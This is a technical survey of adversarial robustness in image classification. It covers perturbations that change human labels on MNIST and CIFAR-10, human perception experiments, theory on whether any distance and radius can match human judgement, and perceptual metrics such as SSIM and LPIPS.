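Tramèr and colleagues automated the redrawing of digits. They chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which networks could resist large changes. To alter a digit with as small an L0 change as possible, their program works as follows:

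1. Collect the training digits that have a different label, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Make many copies of each one, rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slanted by up to 20% and resized by up to 50%. People still read the copies as the same digits.
3. Choose the copy that differs from the original in the fewest pixels.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and sort them into connected groups.
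5. Try every combination of these groups on the original, and use an image-generating network to judge which result looks most like a real digit of the new class.

In one case, an 8 differed from the nearest 3 in three groups of pixels, and changing one group was enough to make it look like a 3. The last two steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. The successful examples had a median of 25 changed pixels, about 3% of the image.

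The L-infinity version is simpler. It picks a target digit that is easy to reach, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, aligns it with the original, and moves every pixel by at most ε towards its value in the target.

The program altered 100 digits for each setting, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit. Forty evaluators then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators who saw it agreed on a label other than the original. On unaltered digits, all the evaluators agreed in 98 out of 100 cases.

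| Change | Automated | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The difference between 37% and 88% means that the program missed most of the opportunities at 0.4, so its success rates underestimate how many digits have a differently labelled image within the radius.

Pixel changes within an L-infinity limit of 0.4 can change which digit a person sees in an MNIST image. Nearly every MNIST pixel is black (0) or white (1), so within this limit a black pixel can rise to 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6. A person may see a new digit in the grey strokes and take the faded parts of the old one for background. A program that rounds every value to 0 or 1 recovers the original digit exactly, so it is perfectly robust at 0.4 but cannot detect the new strokes.

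### Robust networks agreed with people less often

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several networks on the digits whose labels had changed, and counted how often each network gave the same new label as people. The table shows this agreement and ordinary robust accuracy for three models. Binary-ABS is a robust model that first turns every pixel black or white.

| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
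|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| PGD training at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

All the models agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. On the altered ones, every robust model did worse than the undefended network. The percentages at 0.3 come from only 21 digits, so the gap between 33% and 0% is seven images. But the same ordering appears at 0.4 and in the L0 test. In the L0 test, the undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, while five robust models agreed between 27% and 58% of the time.

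A further experiment varied the training radius for the same kind of network. As the L-infinity radius rose from 0 to 0.4, robust accuracy rose and agreement with people fell, even at radii below 0.1. The loss of agreement extended beyond the training radius, but the robustness hardly did. A network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy against changes of 0.3, yet it did worse than an undefended network on digits that people had relabelled after changes of 0.3 or more.

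### A certificate for the original labels

In 2019, Huan Zhang and colleagues trained an MNIST network that, for 87% of the test digits, provably still gives the original digit's correct label after any change within an L-infinity radius of 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automated examples at 0.4, including those that had not changed the label people gave. The network gave the original label for 96% of them, a higher rate than the certificate guaranteed. Its labels matched people's labels on 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, they matched on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

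These figures follow almost directly from how often people changed their labels. The automated changes altered the label people gave to 37% of the digits, so a network that always gives the original label can be right only on the other 63%. The changes made by hand altered 88% of the labels, which leaves 12%.

The proof correctly guarantees that the network's answer stays constant, but the 87% counts as accuracy only if the true label stays constant too.

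### Why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem

A network that ignores the strokes that distinguish one digit from another might be expected to do badly on ordinary digits too. It does not, because the test digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, and the collection contains almost nothing like the altered images. Tramèr and colleagues describe the mechanism with a small model. Each "image" has a hidden class z, either +1 or −1, and two of its values are

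$$x_1 = \frac{z}{2}, \qquad x_2 = \begin{cases} +z & \text{with probability close to 1} \\ -z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The true label is the sign of $x_1$. Outside the training set, $x_2$ is almost unrelated to the class, but the way the training set was curated left the two strongly correlated. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_2$ is therefore almost always right on the training data, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. If an attacker changes $x_1$ by 0.6, the true label reverses but the classifier's answer stays the same.

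In this model, robust training at a radius of 0.99 rewards the classifier for using $x_2$, the wrong value, because it is harder to change than $x_1$. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number predicts the digit 8 fairly well in that dataset and hardly changes under L-infinity noise, but it does not make a digit an 8.

If such a shortcut is the cause, varying the irrelevant features during training should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker rotated and shifted, then altered within an L-infinity radius. These networks agreed with people more often than those trained without the rotations and shifts, but at large radii they still did worse than an undefended network.

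### Small objects in photographs

A change that is small in pixel distance can also replace the subject of a natural photograph. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, a pineapple replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph, at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. In another, a strawberry replaces a hermit crab at a distance of 22. Random noise of the same L2 size does not change the subject of either photograph.

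At a resolution of 224 by 224, an L2 distance of 19 is enough to change each colour value in a square of about 37 by 37 pixels by 0.3. That can cover a small bird. Spread over the whole photograph, the same distance amounts to a change of about 0.05 per value. A network that is robust to all changes of size 19 must therefore ignore the pineapple, and a network that notices the pineapple cannot be robust to all of them. The same conflict arises in any collection with small objects. (Whether some other distance or radius could avoid it is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

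Similar cases exist for the L-infinity norm. Tramèr and colleagues cite work from 2018 in which a patterned change of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another, and some researchers have tried to train networks to resist changes of that size.

### CIFAR-10 at the standard radius

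None of this shows that labels change at 8/255, the radius most CIFAR-10 research uses. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) came to that question while studying whether larger networks and more data would raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to the level of accuracy on unaltered images. The best classifiers label nearly all unaltered images correctly, but the best robust accuracy was then 71%.

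They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the losses under attack. For artificial images as good as real ones, it reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches E, which came out at 0.48. A second fit converts loss to accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496L. Inserting 0.48 gives 0.898, so the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation one spends. Even approaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

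Their best network labelled 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Under AutoAttack, it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, labelled the altered versions of these images. The people were right on about 64% of them on average. Assuming they would also be right on every image the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%.

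Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong label, because the altered image showed a recognisable object of another class. The rest no longer showed any clear object. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

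The agreement between the two figures near 90% is suggestive, but both are rough. One is an extrapolation far beyond any existing network. The other relies on three colleagues' labels and assumes they would have made no mistakes on 7,371 images they never labelled. The colleagues also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause every error.

On the other hand, 727 may be too low a count of the perturbation sets that contain a changed label, because AutoAttack searches for images that fool the network rather than people. Even where AutoAttack failed to fool the network, an image that people would label differently could still lie within the radius. For the same reason, 90% is not the robust accuracy of human vision. Measuring that would require searching directly for images that fool people.

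The number of invalid images also depends on which network the attack targets. An attack can fool an ordinary network with patterns that mean nothing to people, but a robust network resists most such patterns, so the changes that still fool it are more likely to alter what people see. This makes invalid images a bigger problem for measurement as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the attacks used during training produce invalid images too. The network then learns, for example, to label a picture "horse" when people see a deer.

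### The best robust accuracy in 2026

The 2024 network of Bartoldson and colleagues still heads the CIFAR-10 table of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a study of how networks trade robustness against the ability to tell classes apart, also ranks it first. *VanillaBench* instead puts MeanSparse first, at 75.28%. MeanSparse adds a filtering step to the 2024 network, and RobustBench lists it second because a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. The range of 27% to 64% in a *VanillaBench* chart caption therefore has too low an upper limit.

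*DIGN* (November 2026), a method that uses noise to adapt networks that are already robust, reports a higher figure of 76.11% under AutoAttack. A wider version reached 75.68% but labelled only 82.09% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the 2024 network. Reported figures for defences that rely on noise or random changes have sometimes been far too high. One defence that combines a network's answers over randomly transformed copies of an image had reported accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reduced these to 11% and 14% with attacks designed for that defence.

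*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) objects that attacks on this kind of defence had exceeded the permitted radius. With the radius enforced, it measured robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, still less than half the original claim. Some of its attacks within the 8/255 limit produced images that seemed to show the attacker's target class, so it argues that a change in the network's answer should not always count as a failure. Its evidence is a set of example images, which support the finding of Bartoldson and colleagues on a second dataset but do not show how often labels change.

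*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) adds that people easily notice changes of 8/255, though they miss much smaller ones. People can notice a change and still see the same object, but invisibility cannot be the reason the label stays the same at this radius.

### Small changes that shift people's judgements

Some experiments have looked for effects too weak to change the label people give an image, where they still recognise the original object but their judgements shift slightly towards another.

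In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) made two versions of one photograph, for example of an omelette. They altered one so that neural networks would classify it as a cat and the other so that networks would choose a different class. Participants viewed both side by side for as long as they wished and chose which looked more like a cat. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

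If the changes had no influence, people would pick each version half the time. When no pixel value changed by more than 2/255, they picked the version the networks favoured on 52% of trials. A network that wasn't used to make the images picked it on 85.3%. The effect on people was small, with a Cohen's d (the average shift divided by its standard deviation) of about 0.2, but it was statistically reliable with 389 participants, and it grew with the size of the change. Averaged over changes from 2/255 to 16/255, people picked the favoured version five to seven percentage points more often than chance.

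In another experiment, people compared the altered image with a version in which the same pattern of changes was flipped from left to right. Flipping keeps every Lp norm the same, but the pattern no longer lines up with the picture, and people still chose the unflipped version more often. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a single image showed, people made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255, so the bias seldom changes the label people give at these sizes.

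Earlier evidence was weaker. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images varied widely and fell nearly to chance in experiments that controlled the choice of images and answers. People had apparently been guessing from superficial features such as colour. The DeepMind experiments are less open to this objection because both pictures in a pair come from the same photograph and the answer depends on which class the question names.

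Changes generated with a robust network have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs within an L2 distance of 30. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose among nine kinds of animal. When the changes were generated with a network adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 3, about 90% of the answers differed from the original category. When the changes were meant to make people see a particular other animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size generated with an ordinary network had little effect on people, and so did blending in a real photograph of the target animal.

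A distance of 30 is large by the standards of robustness training, about two and a half times the L2 size of changing every value in such an image by 8/255. But two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects recognition. The short viewing time does not seem to explain the result either, since Gaziv and colleagues found much the same disruption with viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

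These findings make the labelling oracle harder to define. The oracle assigns one label to each image, but people can give different answers, and a small change to the image can shift the share giving each answer long before the most common answer changes. The label then depends on the rule for combining answers. Suppose a change reduces the share of people who call a picture a cat from 98% to 60%, and the rest now say "dog". By majority vote, the label is still "cat". Under the 70% rule of Tramèr and colleagues, the picture no longer has an agreed label, while under the rule of Bartoldson and colleagues, a single confident "cat" would keep it valid.

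## Can any distance and radius match human judgement?

Pixel norms fail in both directions, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that neither a better distance nor a more carefully chosen radius can fully solve the problem. They define when a distance agrees with human judgement and show what goes wrong at every radius when it doesn't. They then prove that building a distance that does agree would be as hard as building a perfect classifier.

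### What agreement would require

In their definition, a distance is aligned with the labelling oracle if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image outside it. For every image x, every $x_1$ with the same label as x and every $x_2$ with a different label,

$$\text{dist}(x, x_1) < \text{dist}(x, x_2)$$

This is a very strong demand because it covers every possible image, including those that no collection contains. For example, a close-up of a dog in snow must be nearer to the silhouette of a dog on a beach than to a close-up of a cat in the same snow.

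No Lp norm can satisfy alignment. When a photograph of a dog fades into one of a cat, the label changes at some step, and the images just before and after that step have almost the same pixel values. Alignment would require every other photograph of a dog to be closer to the last dog image than the first cat image is. This failure at the border between classes would matter little if training images never lay near a border. The argument about the radius therefore applies to one training image at a time.

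### Too small or too large

For an image x with label y, Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that turns it into something else:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \text{garbage}\}\}$$

Suppose some harmless alteration of x is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$. If the radius is below $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the perturbation set excludes this alteration, so the network may still misclassify the altered image. Raising the radius above $\varepsilon^*(x)$ adds an image of another class to the set, and training then pushes the network to give that image the wrong label.

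In the photograph where a pineapple replaces a goldfinch, for example, the change has an L2 size of 19, so $\varepsilon^*$ is at most 19. Brightening a photograph of this resolution by 0.1 everywhere leaves the bird as it was but has an L2 size of about 39, so a ball that includes the brighter goldfinch also includes the pineapple.

Too large a radius is a more serious error than too small a radius, because it can train the network to give the same label to images that people would label differently. Too small a radius only leaves out some protection, which another part of training can supply, for instance by adding brightened copies of images. This is a reason to err towards small balls and add separate sets for known harmless changes, although these sets cover only changes that someone thought of.

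### An aligned distance would already be a classifier

The dilemma disappears if the distance is aligned, because every image is then closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove in a lemma that building such a distance is as hard as building a function f with f(x) = O(x) for every image x.

The proof uses one labelled example from each class, or ten images for CIFAR-10. Each new image gets the label of the nearest example. If the distance is aligned, a new image of a dog is closer to the example dog than to the example from any other class, so its label is always right. An aligned distance therefore gives a perfect classifier.

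Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned because every image is closer to its own class than to any other. But it is useless for training because it requires the classifier that training is meant to produce.

The lemma concerns perfect alignment, so an imperfect distance could still be useful. If a distance ranks the right example first for 95% of images, the same construction gives a classifier with 95% accuracy, which ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already exceed on unaltered photographs. But the distance has to be right on altered photographs, where ordinary classifiers fail. Building the 0-or-1 distance from an ordinary classifier would put every adversarial example that fools that classifier at a distance of 1 from its original. A perturbation set with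 a radius below 1 would then leave out exactly the images that training should correct.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, had already compared the implicit distances of a classifier and the oracle. According to their theorems, a single unnecessary feature can make a classifier vulnerable. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, cite the lemma of Tramèr and colleagues as a reason to keep the well-defined Lp norms and change the training instead.

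### Why over-robust networks still pass their tests

In the toy model of Tramèr and colleagues, an over-robust network, meaning one trained at too large a radius, passes its tests by relying on a misleading value $x_2$ instead of the value $x_1$ that defines the class. A parameter k sets how loosely $x_2$ follows the hidden class z:

$$P(x_2 = z) = \frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

In the world at large, k might be 100, and $x_2$ then matches the class 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. People who compile a dataset centre the images and discard odd ones, which is represented in the model by lowering k to just above 1. At k = 1.01, $x_2$ matches the class 99.5% of the time in both the training and test images.

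The model also contains d further values, each only weakly related to the class, with an average of $z/\sqrt{d}$. If d is 10,000, that average is 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other. Their sum still gives the class about 84% of the time at k = 1.01, but shifting each value by 0.02 towards the other class reverses the evidence. A classifier that relies on these values is too sensitive, whereas one that relies on $x_2$ is too invariant. Tramèr and colleagues also try to prove that the most accurate classifier must use the weak values, but their proof has a gap, because $x_1$ alone gives the best possible guess in the model as written. The claim is more plausible in an alternative they mention, where $x_1$ is hard to learn.

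Training on rotated and shifted digits partly restored agreement with people. This is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. In the toy model, randomising every value except $x_1$ leaves the network only $x_1$ to learn from. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues drew ten random rotations and shifts of each digit, ran 40 steps of PGD from each, and trained on the worst result. At radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if they began at 0.2 and raised the radius gradually. Robust accuracy against the combined attack fell as the radius grew. This is a good sign, because a large radius includes digits that people would label differently, so high robust accuracy should be hard to reach. A network trained at 0.4 without the rotations and shifts still had 90% robust accuracy at that radius.

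### How far apart the classes lie in real collections

Training does not require full alignment with human judgement. It draws balls only around the training images, and these cause no contradiction as long as balls with different labels don't overlap. To check for overlap, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the L-infinity distance from every image in four datasets to the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The last column is half the distance between the closest two training images with different labels, which is the radius at which their balls begin to touch.

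| Collection | Usual radius | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Balls touch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In all four datasets, the balls at the usual radius do not overlap.

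Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An image that moves by less than r from its original is less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label cannot change. The lemma uses a similar nearest-neighbour rule, but with one example per class instead of every image that can occur.

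They conclude that robust networks lose accuracy because of how they learn. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images and 43.5% on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised the best robust accuracy on test images from 48.6% to 52.3%.

The measurements show that the usual radii are compatible with the labels in the collections, but not that the label is right for every image inside the balls. This is clearest on MNIST, where no two balls overlap at a radius of 0.3, yet hand-drawn changes of that size altered the label people gave to 26% of the digits. The separation is measured only between images in the collection, so it does not account for the redrawn digits. On CIFAR-10 the balls touch only at about 27/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues found images with changed labels at 8/255.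 L-infinity also makes classes look far apart, because it measures only the largest single difference, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere.

Yang and colleagues say that they measured collections of images, not the full range, and warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. Their result is compatible with that of Bartoldson and colleagues, because a classifier could return the original label throughout every ball and get a perfect score while people still disagreed with it on some of the altered images.

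### A radius for each image

A single radius has to suit the most fragile image in a collection, which leaves the others with less protection than they could have. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, bound the accuracy lost by using a fixed radius r by the share of images that lie within r of the most accurate classifier's boundary. If that share is 2%, the best classifier for robustness at radius r loses at most two percentage points of accuracy.

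However, the loss can jump when the radius is slightly larger than a safe one. Suppose half of all images are at position 0 on a line and belong to class A, and the other half are at position 1 and belong to class B. At a radius of 0.49, a classifier that switches from A to B at the midpoint is accurate and robust. At 0.51, the balls around the two positions overlap, so no classifier can be correct throughout both. A classifier that always answers A then has as good a robust score as any other, but it is wrong on half the images. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can disagree on half of the data in this way.

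They propose setting the radius of each training image to a fraction c of its distance from the nearest image with a different label:

$$r(x) = c \cdot \min_{i:\, y_i \ne y} \|x - x_i\|$$

If c is at most one half, balls with different labels cannot overlap. The paper proves that a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on random points from these balls still becomes accurate as the data grow, provided that each image has only one correct label. Its experiments use artificial data. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) also argues that using one radius for a whole dataset can lower both accuracy and robustness. It proves that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers can approach the best possible accuracy and be more robust wherever this is possible without lowering accuracy.

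Chowdhury and Urner's rule would have the same weakness on real photographs as the separation measurements. With c at one half and L-infinity distance, every CIFAR-10 training image would get a radius of at least 27/255, more than three times the usual one. A much smaller c would avoid this, but the dataset alone isn't enough to determine how small c should be, because that depends on how people label images outside the dataset.

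Addepalli and colleagues inspected altered images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN. High-contrast images kept their apparent class at large radii, while low-contrast images changed class at smaller radii. The evidence is mostly a set of example images, but the pattern makes sense because a smaller change can erase a faint outline.

They also report results for standard adversarial training, which ignores the difference. Doubling the CIFAR-10 radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 81.1% to 64.9%. In one of their examples, an altered image of a frog looks partly like a deer, but the model is still trained to label it "frog".

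Their method trains in the usual way up to three quarters of the maximum radius, which is 12/255 for a maximum of 16/255. Beyond that it alternates between two kinds of step:

- One step searches for an image that fools the network but stays close to the original according to LPIPS, the distance computed by a neural network. The network must treat this image like the original.
- The other step uses an unrestricted attack, which may have changed the class. The target is a weighted average of the network's output for the original and its output for an even more strongly altered version, so the network may partly change its answer.

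With a larger network, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose to 58.0%, from 56.2% for the best earlier method Addepalli and colleagues tested. Against attacks at 16/255 that tend to leave the class intact, it rose from 30.9% to 35.3%, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 85.3%. The method needs no human labels during training because it uses the network's own output in place of the oracle, but the target is therefore wrong whenever the network is wrong about what an altered image shows. Addepalli and colleagues also assume that 8/255 is safe for every CIFAR-10 image, but the labels collected by Bartoldson and colleagues contradict this for some images.

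Choosing a radius for each image can prevent false labels, but it does not resolve the whole dilemma, because $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is already defined for a single image. Even a ball that stops just short of the pineapple excludes the brighter goldfinch.

### Starting from what people cannot tell apart

In *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, Kamberov starts with perception instead of a distance. He uses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's definition, under which two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if that person cannot then use any knowledge that they are distinct. Kamberov calls such inputs Doppelgängers. Every image is indiscriminable from itself, and if x is indiscriminable from y, then y is indiscriminable from x. But the relation is often not transitive. An image x can look the same as y, and y the same as z, while x and z look different.

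Under Weber's law, a finding from nineteenth-century psychology, the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of its strength. If that fraction is 10% for the brightness of a grey square, an observer cannot tell 100 from 108, because the difference becomes noticeable only at 110. The observer also cannot tell 108 from 116, because the threshold is now 118.8. But 100 and 116 are visibly different. Fifteen steps, each too small to notice, are enough to get from a dark square at 50 to a light one at 200.

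Any classifier that calls the first square "dark" and the last one "light" must change its answer somewhere along the chain, where it gives different labels to two squares that nobody can tell apart. Better training cannot prevent this. Kamberov therefore calls a classification problem well defined only if some classifier can use all the labels without giving different labels to two inputs that look the same. If inputs connected by a chain belong to the same group, the problem is well defined exactly when there are at least as many groups as labels.

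For photographs, the answer depends on which images count as possible inputs. Any image stored with values from 0 to 255 can be changed into any other in at most 255 steps, each changing every value by no more than 1. If all such steps are invisible, the possible images form a single group, and no problem with two or more labels is well defined. If only photographs that a camera might take count, many of these sequences are ruled out because they pass through other images.

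Kamberov also derives a distance from the relation. Let n be the number of steps in the shortest chain of lookalikes between x and y. The distance is

$$d_w(x, y) = \frac{n}{1+n}$$

and it is 1 if no chain exists. Lookalikes are 1/2 apart and images two steps apart are at 2/3. This distance comes entirely from what people can discriminate, but it need not be aligned with their labels. On the scale of greys, the last "dark" square is closer to the first "light" one than to most other dark squares. The distance is aligned if each class forms exactly one group, because all images of a class are then less than 1 apart and images of different classes are at distance 1.

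A longer version of the work, Kamberov's *Golyadkin's Torment* (2024), shows that one can always describe such a relation by a measure of contrast and a threshold for each input. So in principle, a measure and a set of individual radii that match human discrimination always exist. The general construction sets the contrast to 0 for lookalikes and 1 for all other pairs, so it requires knowing in advance which pairs look alike, as does the 0-or-1 distance of Tramèr and colleagues.

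Another of Kamberov's results concerns the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Suppose the problem is well defined, each class makes up 10% of all inputs, and the lookalikes of any one input make up at least 1%. If a classifier is right on more than 90% of every class, each input it mislabels must have a lookalike that it labels correctly, because otherwise the mislabelled lookalikes alone would make up at least a tenth of the class. Removing the errors then improves both accuracy and robustness. The condition is very demanding for photographs, since the lookalikes of any one picture are a tiny share of all pictures.

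The theory explains why a perfect match is impossible where classes shade into each other, but not how much of the mismatch on photographs has this cause. Kamberov shows two nearly identical pictures of a cat that a network labels "tabby" and "Persian". This is a real mistake if the cat is plainly a tabby, but much less of one if the cat is a borderline case. To tell which it is, we need to know where people find the classes ambiguous, and research on just noticeable differences provides this information mainly for simple quantities such as brightness and pitch.

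### Judging arbitrary situations

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses whether adversarial training could make learned judgements reliable more generally. It describes the experiments of Gaziv and colleagues as encouraging, because attacks on their robust networks also changed what people saw.

One reader asked how to choose a reasonable maximum radius, and another suggested training just below the radius at which a robust network's error rises sharply, because the altered images seem to start fooling people near that radius. The MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues count against this rule. At a radius of 0.4, a network trained at 0.3 fails almost completely, while one trained at 0.4 does not. The radius at which error jumps therefore depends on the training radius, but people's labels do not depend on how a network was trained.

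Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the comments. The essay's larger worry is an AI system that correctly judges whether an action is good in nearly all ordinary cases, but then guides a vast search through unusual ones. Adversarial training for such a system would require specifying what an attacker may change and knowing the correct judgement for each altered case. Dai doubted that one could use the standard shortcut of assuming that anything within a certain distance of a labelled example has the same label.

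The alternative is to ask people about arbitrary situations during training. Dai considered this slow and expensive, and also risky because human judgement may have adversarial examples too. The replies mostly discussed other parts of the comment, such as whether larger vision models rely on shape more than texture, and none proposed a distance between situations.

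## Distances computed by neural networks

A distance can be more useful than an Lp norm without matching human judgement perfectly. Since 2018, many researchers have measured the distance between two images by comparing what a neural network computes from them instead of comparing their pixels. Such a distance can stay small when a photograph is shifted or brightened, and adversarial training can use it to define the perturbation set. However, small changes to an image can fool the network that computes the distance, just as they can fool a classifier.

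### SSIM and LPIPS

SSIM (structural similarity), which Zhou Wang and colleagues published in 2004, needs no neural network. At each position of a small sliding window, it compares the mean brightness μ, the variance σ² and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of the two patches:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The whole image's score is the average over all windows. SSIM is not very sensitive to changes in brightness. Adding 0.1 to every value of a patch with a mean of 0.5 lowers the score only from 1 to 0.98. But SSIM still compares values at the same position. If the one-pixel black and white stripes shift by a pixel, the covariance reaches its most negative possible value and the score falls to about −1, the minimum.

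LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares activations, the numbers that a network's internal layers produce on the way to an answer. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced it. The computation has five steps:

1. Pass both images through a network trained to classify photographs, often AlexNet from 2012, and record the activations of several layers. Each layer gives a coarse grid with a list of numbers at every position.
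2. Normalise the list at every position to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's lists from the other's, position by position.
4. Optionally, multiply each number by a weight learned from human judgements.
5. Square the differences, add them up at each position, average over the positions in a layer, and add up the layers. The distance is the square root of the total.

In the notation of *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, the result is

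$$d^2(x,y) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot \big(\hat g^{(l)}_{h,w}(x) - \hat g^{(l)}_{h,w}(y)\big) \big\|_2^2$$

where $\hat g^{(l)}_{h,w}$ is the normalised list at position (h, w) of layer l, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the height and width of the grid, and $w_l$ holds the weights.

Suppose a single layer has four positions with two numbers at each, and all weights are 1. At one position the first image gives (3, 4) and the second gives (4, 3), while the other positions match. Normalising turns these into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared difference is 0.08, the average over four positions is 0.02, and the distance is √0.02, about 0.14. If the second image gave (6, 8) instead, the distance would be zero, because normalising removes the overall strength of the response.

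Each activation depends on an area of the image, so a small shift usually changes an activation less than it changes a single pixel. But even shifts too small to notice affected LPIPS, so Abhijay Ghildyal and Feng Liu modified its layers in 2022.

To learn and test the weights, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements online. In most trials, a person saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, colour changes and the artefacts of image-processing networks. Zhang and colleagues used small patches so that people would judge low-level appearance more than the picture's meaning. As a check, they showed people two patches for one second each and asked whether the patches were the same.

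Activations predicted people's choices much better than SSIM did, even when the network had learned without labels. A network with random parameters did considerably worse. A function fitted directly to the judgements failed to generalise, even though the collection was large. Zhang and colleagues suggest that perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning to predict important structure in the world. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether deep features are necessary and builds a distance from simple linear predictions. It also cites evidence that better classifiers can give worse perceptual distances.

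### CLIP, DINO and DreamSim

Encoders such as CLIP and DINO reduce a whole image x to a single embedding φ(x). CLIP learned from images paired with captions, and DINO from images alone. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two embeddings:

$$\text{sim}(x_1,x_2) = \frac{\phi(x_1)\cdot\phi(x_2)}{\|\phi(x_1)\|_2\,\|\phi(x_2)\|_2}$$

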